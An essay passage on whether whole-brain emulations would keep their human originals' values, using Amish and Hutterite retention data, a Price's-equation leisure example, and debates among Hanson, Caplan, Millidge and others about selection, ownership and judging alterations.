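Strict churches try to preserve a whole way of life. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, dress plainly, limit their use of technology and travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 Amish and that their number doubles about every twenty years. At least 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults.

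Most of this growth comes from births. The demographer Cory Anderson, who studied records of more than 263,000 Amish people, told Penn State that the average Amish woman has 6.1 children. If 85 per cent of those children stay, each woman adds about 5.2 people to the next generation, and a little over two would be enough to keep the population steady. The Amish could lose more than half of their children and still grow, whereas a group with the American average of 1.5 children would shrink even if all of them stayed.

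Keeping children does matter when Amish groups are compared with one another. Hickey (2011), in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, gives retention rates for three groups in Ohio in 2005. The last column of the table shows what would happen over five generations if those rates continued:

| Group, strictest first | Children who stayed | Descendants still in the group after five generations |
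|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | 97% | 86% |
| Old Order | 86% | 47% |
| New Order | 60% | 8% |

The strictest Amish may have an advantage in births too. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* describes a study of 37,000 households in which the very strict Swartzentruber Amish had the most children. If success means numbers, these figures count against the idea that guarding a way of life moderately works best, because the groups that guard theirs hardest are growing fastest.

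The Amish have not succeeded if success means power. They make up only about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada. They reject military service and end formal schooling at the eighth grade, so they depend on other people to defend the country and staff its hospitals. Population growth might eventually make them more powerful, but they would have to sustain their current growth rate for nearly two centuries to match the present population of the United States.

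High retention doesn't prove deep conviction either. Hickey points out that young people from the strictest groups are the least prepared for life outside, and that the church cuts off anyone who leaves after baptism. Nobody can tell how many would stay if they had a high-school education, because there is no comparable group of Amish who have one. Strict groups also tend to live in more secluded places, according to the Washington Examiner's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. An owner could make it even harder for an emulation to leave, but that would keep her working without preserving her values.

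Strictness doesn't always succeed. Early nineteenth-century Quakers dressed plainly and expelled people who broke the rules. As members left, Hickey writes, Quaker communities either relaxed their rules or died out. Expulsion didn't frighten people much, since many former members stayed close to their Quaker friends and relatives. Anyone who looked only at today's strict churches would miss these failures.

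The Hutterites, who share their property, show how easily a population count can leave out such losses. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 58,392 of them in 544 North American colonies, about 130 times the 443 people who began the colonies in the 1870s. But about 1,265 Hutterites had emigrated from Russia, and about two-thirds of them chose not to live communally. The growth figure therefore excludes the majority of migrants, who gave up the group's most distinctive practice.

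Growth can also slow or reverse. Hutterite women averaged more than ten births until the middle of the twentieth century but only 4.8 by 1990. A group that refuses to fight can keep its values only while its neighbours allow it to. Centuries earlier, in Moravia, the Hutterite church had grown to more than fifty thousand members, according to the Manitoba Historical Society's *The Hutterians*, before war and persecution destroyed most of it. Success brought hostility even in Canada, where the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren* recounts how people in rural Alberta blamed the colonies for the decline of family farms. In 1942 the province restricted the colonies' purchases of land.

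The Amish and Hutterites have changed some customs while trying to protect what they consider essential. Many Amish now work in small industries instead of farming, and some use mobile phones. Hutterites have kept their religious beliefs, German dialect and colony schools, but The Canadian Encyclopedia notes that some colonies ban television and others allow it. This looks like a sensible way to guard goals while letting other things change. But researchers can measure buggy use and baptisms much more easily than they can compare what humility meant to an Amish farmer in 1800 with what it means to his descendants.

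### How large a group can agree

Hanson's claim about scale fits these churches well. An Amish congregation usually has 20 to 40 households and sets its own rules, and no central authority governs all the congregations. When a Hutterite colony approaches 150 people, it starts planning to split in two. Elizabethtown College lists church and leadership conflicts among the reasons the Amish start new settlements. So these groups preserve agreement partly by separating people who disagree.

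Large companies solve this problem differently, by reducing the number of people who need to agree. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations control Investor AB, an investment company with at most 76 people at its headquarters. Thomsen writes that Investor AB controls businesses with more than 600,000 employees. Those employees work under contract and needn't share the foundations' aims. Carlsmith's distinction between owners and workers is therefore already common in business, and a lineage of emulations could use it to direct far more workers than it could persuade to share its goals.

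### What copying would change

Much of the drift in these groups comes from new people. Foundations have to find directors, communes usually start with adults who grew up elsewhere, and every Amish child has to decide whether to join. Few Amish leave after joining, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*. The Amish largely avoid the hiring problem that Christiano describes, because they take in almost nobody from outside. Anderson found only 154 converts over 70 or 80 years.

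A lineage of emulations could grow without recruiting or raising new members. It could test one template for loyalty and copy it a million times, so it wouldn't need a rule such as a ban on alcohol to find out who was loyal. Guarding its values would therefore probably be easier than the experience of human groups suggests. It would also have less trouble interpreting a charter if it could consult its archived founder.

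Emulations would still face some of the disadvantages of guarding goals. Foundation-owned companies grow slowly partly because they are reluctant to share control with investors, and a lineage of copies that needed outside money to buy computers would also have to choose between keeping control and growing faster. It would also need someone to enforce its property rights, as the Danish agency enforces charters. Copying would not stop the lineage's values from changing through years of work and learning, and the records of communes and churches barely measure that kind of change.

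Copying would also remove a useful filter. When young Amish people disagree with the church, many leave, and those who stay are more committed on average. A copied accountant who loses faith in her lineage's aims may never face that choice, so the lineage would have to rely on tests or regularly give its members the chance to leave.

Hanson's point about scale is weaker evidence for emulations than for people. His examples run from a single organism, whose values are well integrated, through teams and firms to nations. But a human body has tens of trillions of cells, which cooperate largely because they are copies of one original, while the members of a nation mostly aren't close relatives. Emulations copied from one template might therefore agree on a much larger scale than any church or firm has managed. But copies that spent years in different trades would be more like two Hutterite colonies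 after a split, which may come to disagree about things like television even though they started with the same beliefs.

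## Whether the surviving values would be recognisably the originals'

It is unclear what it would mean for a population of emulations to have kept its originals' values. The same problem arises if a Hutterite colony splits and one half later allows television, because members of both halves can sincerely believe that they have kept the founders' faith. For emulations, at least three readings of "kept its originals' values" matter.

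A lineage is *faithful* if its surviving copies want what their own original wanted. A population is *representative* if its members hold the same range of values as the people first scanned, in roughly the same proportions. A population's values are *endorsed* if the originals would approve of them after learning what the survivors know and having time to think.

Resets, tests and archives can help make lineages faithful, but they don't make the population representative. Whether the originals would endorse the resulting values is separate from both questions. If the accountant's copies become more generous than she was, her lineage is unfaithful, but she might be proud of it.

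### Faithful lineages in an unrepresentative population

Suppose a company scans three people who value leisure at 8, 5 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and starts 100 copies of each. Copying is perfect and nobody's score ever changes. In each round, the lineage that scores 8 stays the same size, the one that scores 5 grows by a factor of 1.1, and the one that scores 2 grows by a factor of 1.3, because its members get more done.

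| Round | Copies scoring 8 | Copies scoring 5 | Copies scoring 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 16% | 25% | 59% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 6% | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 96% | 2.1 |

Price's equation, which splits a change in the average into selection between lineages and change within them, puts all of this in the selection term. In the first round, the covariance between growth and the leisure score is −0.3 and average growth is 1.133, so

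$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{-0.3}{1.133} + 0 \approx -0.26$$

The zero is the change within lineages. To hold the average at 5 in that round, every copy would have to value leisure 0.26 points more than her original did. So in this example, the population can keep its original average only if copies don't keep their originals' values.

Over the 20 rounds the population grows about 66-fold, or about six doublings. If it doubled every three weeks, as Shulman thinks an emulation economy might, the whole shift would take only about 18 weeks.

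However, selection between faithful lineages can only change how common each set of values is. It can't create a new one, so the average can approach 2 but never fall below it. For a population to place no value on leisure, either an original must already have felt that way, which Bostrom thinks we should expect, or values must have drifted within a lineage and selection then spread the change.

The average can also stay the same while the population changes a lot. Suppose the lineage that scores 8 also grows by a factor of 1.3, perhaps because people who enjoy themselves negotiate well. After 20 rounds the average is still exactly 5, but fewer than 2 per cent of copies score 5. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Gwern expects something similar in an imagined world of genetic clones, where families settle over many lifetimes into the occupations that suit them best. Extreme types do well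 there, and the distribution of traits looks less like a bell curve and more like a square or a V. The clumping should be sharper among emulations, because fresh copies are identical while clones only resemble one another.

### Who would choose the originals

The three people in the example had already been selected. In a 2010 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?*, Hanson expects investors to make trillions of copies of "dozens of most suitable humans", then choose among a vast number of small alterations to each. Suitable people would accept long hours, low wages, their own deletion and a high failure rate among trainees, and would have little interest in children. In his later book, about 1,000 lineages earn most of the wages, and in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* he takes the few hundred most productive people alive today as the best guide to what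 emulations would be like.

Choosing so few people has a large effect even when productivity is only loosely related to what they value. Suppose a million people volunteer, investors choose the 300 most productive, and the correlation between productivity and indifference to leisure is 0.2. If both traits follow bell curves, the chosen 300 will average 3.7 standard deviations above the volunteers' average in productivity and about 0.7 above it in indifference to leisure. A typical member would care less about leisure than 77 per cent of the volunteers. Even if a later population matched the values of those 300 people exactly, it could still seem odd to everyone else.

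Hanson also expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the earliest originals would be volunteers at the peak of their careers. He thinks firms would soon turn to promising children, who have more capacity to learn. Even gifted 13-year-olds' values change considerably over the next twenty years, so faithfulness is harder to define for a child's lineage, which has no settled adult values to preserve. The people who trained the first copies might shape the lineage's values more than the child did.

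An emulation that works hard may still want other things. Hanson thinks early emulations would adapt mostly through strong self-control that depends on deluding themselves, and only partly through changes in what they want. Overcoming Bias' *Forage vs Farm Future* similarly suggests that the stoicism and self-sacrifice that farming societies taught might help people accept strange new conditions. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes another method in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). An employer keeps one emulation permanently on holiday, makes a thousand copies of her each morning, works them all day and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure and starts work cheerfully. Such a lineage could score 8 for leisure for ever while nearly all of its members did nothing but work, and its original might be appalled by this even though the lineage had kept her values.

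### Who would own the templates

A lineage that owns its template can decide which saved state to copy, and can refuse to copy someone who has lost something the lineage cares about. An employer who owns the template wants to keep it stable so that the copies work the same way every day, but she may not mind what they feel about music or their families.

Ownership makes little difference while the template stays the same, because a reset restores everything, but it matters at each update. Suppose the company trains two candidates for the next template, each with a 5 per cent chance of having lost her love of music, and both equally good at tax. An employer who doesn't care about music picks one at random. After 20 updates, the chance that the template still loves music is about 36 per cent. A lineage that owned the template would pick whichever candidate still loved music, so it would lose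 this value only if both candidates had lost it at the same update. Its chance of keeping the value through all 20 updates would be 95 per cent.

In that example, the lineage loses no output and only has to ask both candidates about music. The choice would be harder if the candidate who had lost interest in music were also 2 per cent better at her job. An employer would hire her without noticing the trade-off.

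The economist Bryan Caplan thinks employers would go much further. In a review on Econlib (2016), he asks why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with almost no personal life who serve without complaint. In his view, humans would at first control which brains to copy, and most wouldn't regard emulations as people. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything to frighten them. Caplan (2016) also argues that owners would know exactly what to demand. They could give a few dozen copies a life-or-death reason to excel, see what those copies achieved, and threaten the rest with pain if they did worse.

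Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* that the first volunteers would come from a world that forbids slavery and wouldn't expect to become slaves. He also looked for evidence that docile people work better. In the standard model of personality, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but it correlates more strongly with neuroticism, which doesn't. He adds that threats work for rowing a galley or picking cotton, but much less well for jobs that need initiative or careful thought, and that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, an owner would make little profit.

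Hanson's argument from history, that slaves were usually a minority, is less secure. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of his claims about the past are wrong and that others are open to dispute. Hanson himself points out that slaves might not remain a minority. If the law allowed slavery and even one productive emulation became a slave, copies of her could fill every job where slavery was profitable. The number of slaves would then depend on the number of such jobs, even if few of the originals were enslaved.

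Human owners might also find it hard to keep control. A commenter on Caplan's post notes that if a human owner checked on her emulated workers once a day, they would experience around three years between checks. She would need emulated managers, who would probably feel some sympathy for the workers under them. Firms that gave those managers little freedom would presumably adapt too slowly to survive.

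I find no good way to settle from this how submissive the typical emulation would be.

 

Caplan is more convincing about what the answer depends on. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he told Hanson that the entire analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. Neither Hanson's originals, who are driven high achievers, nor Caplan's, who are servants, are representative of humanity.

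Ownership also affects whose values direct the economy's spending. If human shareholders own the templates, Caplan expects them to be fabulously rich and in charge, so the economy might serve ordinary human wishes whatever its workers wanted. But he doubts this would last in the world Hanson describes. If each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, and a hundred generations passed each calendar year, the chance that they would seize it within a year would be about 40 per cent. Docile workers would be less likely to try, and Caplan himself expects selection for docility to be strong enough that emulations would pose no serious threat to humans.

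### Whether competition could favour kindness again

Millidge is more hopeful in his December 2025 talk. He argues that harsh competition produced human values, so it is not certain to destroy them. Groups whose members cooperate defeat individuals who fight each other. Affection and friendship help people cooperate, while anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as kindness, duty and justice that they could teach their children.

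He also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

This could change the leisure example. Suppose the lineage that scores 2 grows more slowly as its share of the population, $p$, rises, because its trades become crowded and clients dislike depending on one supplier. If its growth factor is $1.3 - 0.4p$, it falls to 1.1 once the lineage makes up half the population, the same as for the lineage that scores 5. The two then share the population equally, with an average score of 3.5 instead of 2. The lineage that scores 8 still dwindles, so this kind of diversity protects some of the originals' values without making the population representative of the originals.

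Millidge mainly discusses newly designed AI, which would have to acquire something like human values. Emulations would start with those values, which would then only have to survive competition. A commenter on the talk distinguishes habits that people work out for themselves from drives that evolution built in, which are much harder to lose. A child who learns to ask her parents for lifts, for example, drops the habit once she can drive. An emulated accountant's fondness for her friends is built in, and engineers who barely understood her brain would struggle to remove it. Investors could still choose originals who had less of it.

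Cooperation supports these values only under certain conditions, several of which Millidge lists himself. These conditions look rather different when most of the people involved are copies of one another.

**Similar power.** A party that can ignore all the others has no need to be fair to them. Fresh copies of one template are equally able, but Hanson expects them to run at different speeds, typically in steps of about eight to one. A copy one step faster therefore has about eight days to plan for each day the slower copy has. The gaps between lineages could be larger. Millidge points out that a party stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than a coalition of all its rivals. A lineage with 59 per cent of the population, as in round 5 of the first example, may already be stronger than all the others combined.

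**Repeated dealings.** Suppose two emulations each get 3 if both deal honestly and 1 if both cheat, and a cheat gets 5 from an honest partner. If a victim never trusts the cheat again, honesty pays when the chance $\delta$ of another deal satisfies

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A copy who will exist for an hour may have almost no chance of meeting the same client again, so the prospect of repeat business gives her no reason to be honest. Her lineage, however, may deal with that client's lineage thousands of times. The incentive to be fair therefore moves from the individual to the lineage, which can adopt a policy of fairness that its members follow even if they feel nothing for the client.

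**Reputation.** This condition should hold very well. Hanson expects the leading lineages to be known by single names and to know each other thoroughly. If one copy gains 1,000 by cheating and each of its million sister copies loses 1 when the news spreads, the lineage loses a thousand times what it gained. Emulations would also agree to spend time in simulations that they couldn't tell from reality, so anyone offered a chance to cheat would suspect a test. But Millidge worries that if monitoring made cheating impossible, people might stop needing trust, gratitude or a sense of honour, because many human values exist to prevent cheating.

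Rules such as "don't steal" save people with limited computation from working out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A mind that could always do the calculation would have less use for the rule. Emulations have human brains, and at subsistence wages they couldn't afford to think for a week about a petty theft. But for a large contract, a lineage could have a hundred copies spend a subjective year looking for the best moment to break it, and at a thousand times human speed they would finish in about nine hours. Habits of honesty would then be most likely to survive in small matters.

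Together, the conditions favour fair dealing between lineages. They favour kindness within a lineage much less, because its copies already share their aims and can cooperate without winning each other's trust. Curiosity might survive mainly in the copies that a lineage sends to train or do research, since a copy that repeats the same hour of work has nothing to explore.

Fair dealing isn't the same as caring, either. Another commenter compares such a society to one made up only of companies. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but nobody would value a world that contained nothing else. The objection is weaker for emulations that keep whole human minds than for the machines Millidge discusses.

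### Whether the originals would approve

Alexander and Hanson reached opposite conclusions about much the same imagined emulations. Alexander fears that small alterations and stimulant drugs would leave workers who never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. He sees almost no difference between an economy of such workers and an economy of machines. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander himself has a demanding job, writes long essays in his spare time, and is exactly the kind of person an emulation economy would want to copy as he is. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships, so employers would have reasons to keep all three. This is a fair point about the early years, but it is less reassuring about a later period, when firms have had time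 to learn which parts of a working mind they can do without.

If two thoughtful people disagree this much, the originals would too. In the leisure example, the person who scored 8 would probably be dismayed by a population that averages 2.1, while the person who scored 2 might be delighted. The result of a vote would depend on who could vote. The fastest-growing lineage would have a third of the votes if each original had one, but 96 per cent if each copy alive after 20 rounds had one.

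How closely the survivors resemble the originals also depends on how broadly one describes a value. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson made this point to the AI researcher Katja Grace. Someone who loves a song may not mind if people forget it, so long as they still like hip hop. Perhaps hip hop could go too if people kept music, and music could go if they kept something else that was difficult, impressive and enjoyable. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace could at least reject a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. For the accountant, the sequence might run from cathedrals to beautiful buildings to any large project that people love. A lineage that had abandoned cathedrals for space telescopes would have kept the value only under the broadest of these descriptions.

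The human past gives some idea of how people might judge their distant successors. In another conversation, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an ancient Greek or Egyptian would be shocked by the modern world but would come to see a lot of good in it and, on reflection, endorse changes such as the end of slavery. Hanson replies that they might not forgive other changes, including neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and more concern for romance than for family. Caplan finds Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians at least as believable as modern ones, which suggests to him that human nature is largely constant. But all these people had ordinary human bodies and childhoods, and their societies didn't choose whom to copy.

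Hanson adds that arguments seldom change people's values, and that people mostly go along with the world they live in. This makes endorsement hard to test. An original who only reads a description of the emulation economy may reject it because it sounds strange. If she lives in it for ten years, she may approve of it only because she has adapted, as the survivors did.

### An earlier copy as judge

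Bostrom's safety pact, which lets an unaltered copy of the accountant reverse a change to her mind, is a practical attempt at such a test. Bostrom suggests comparing it with dispositional and ideal observer theories in moral philosophy. Dispositional theories hold that something is valuable if people would value it under suitable conditions, while ideal observer theories appeal to what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of. The unaltered copy is neither fully informed nor impartial, so she might reverse a good change because she doesn't understand it or because she wants the job back.

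Much depends on which version of the accountant judges the alterations. Suppose she values leisure at 8, each alteration lowers this by 0.1, and the judge accepts any result within 0.2 of her own score. If the judge is always the version from just before the latest alteration, she approves every time, and after fifty alterations the score is 3 without anyone having broken the pact. If the judge is always a copy of the original, she accepts the first two alterations and reverses the third.

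The original is therefore much better at stopping gradual change, but she also understands her successors' lives the least of any judge. A lineage could have the latest version judge small alterations and wake the original after every ten or so to judge their combined effect. With a tolerance of 0.2, she would reject the first ten together, so she would need a looser standard or a good explanation of why her successors had changed.

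Who owns the template also matters. A lineage that owns itself can give the judge real authority. An employer could also appoint a judge, but would have little reason to let her reverse an alteration that made the copies work harder if its only other effect was that they lost interest in music.

In the leisure example, even an ideal judge in every lineage would approve of each round, because no copy's values change. To keep the population representative, the three originals would need a joint panel that could limit how fast each lineage grew. They would have to agree on the panel's powers before the copying began, because by round 5 the lineage with the most to lose from a limit would already make up 59 per cent of the population.
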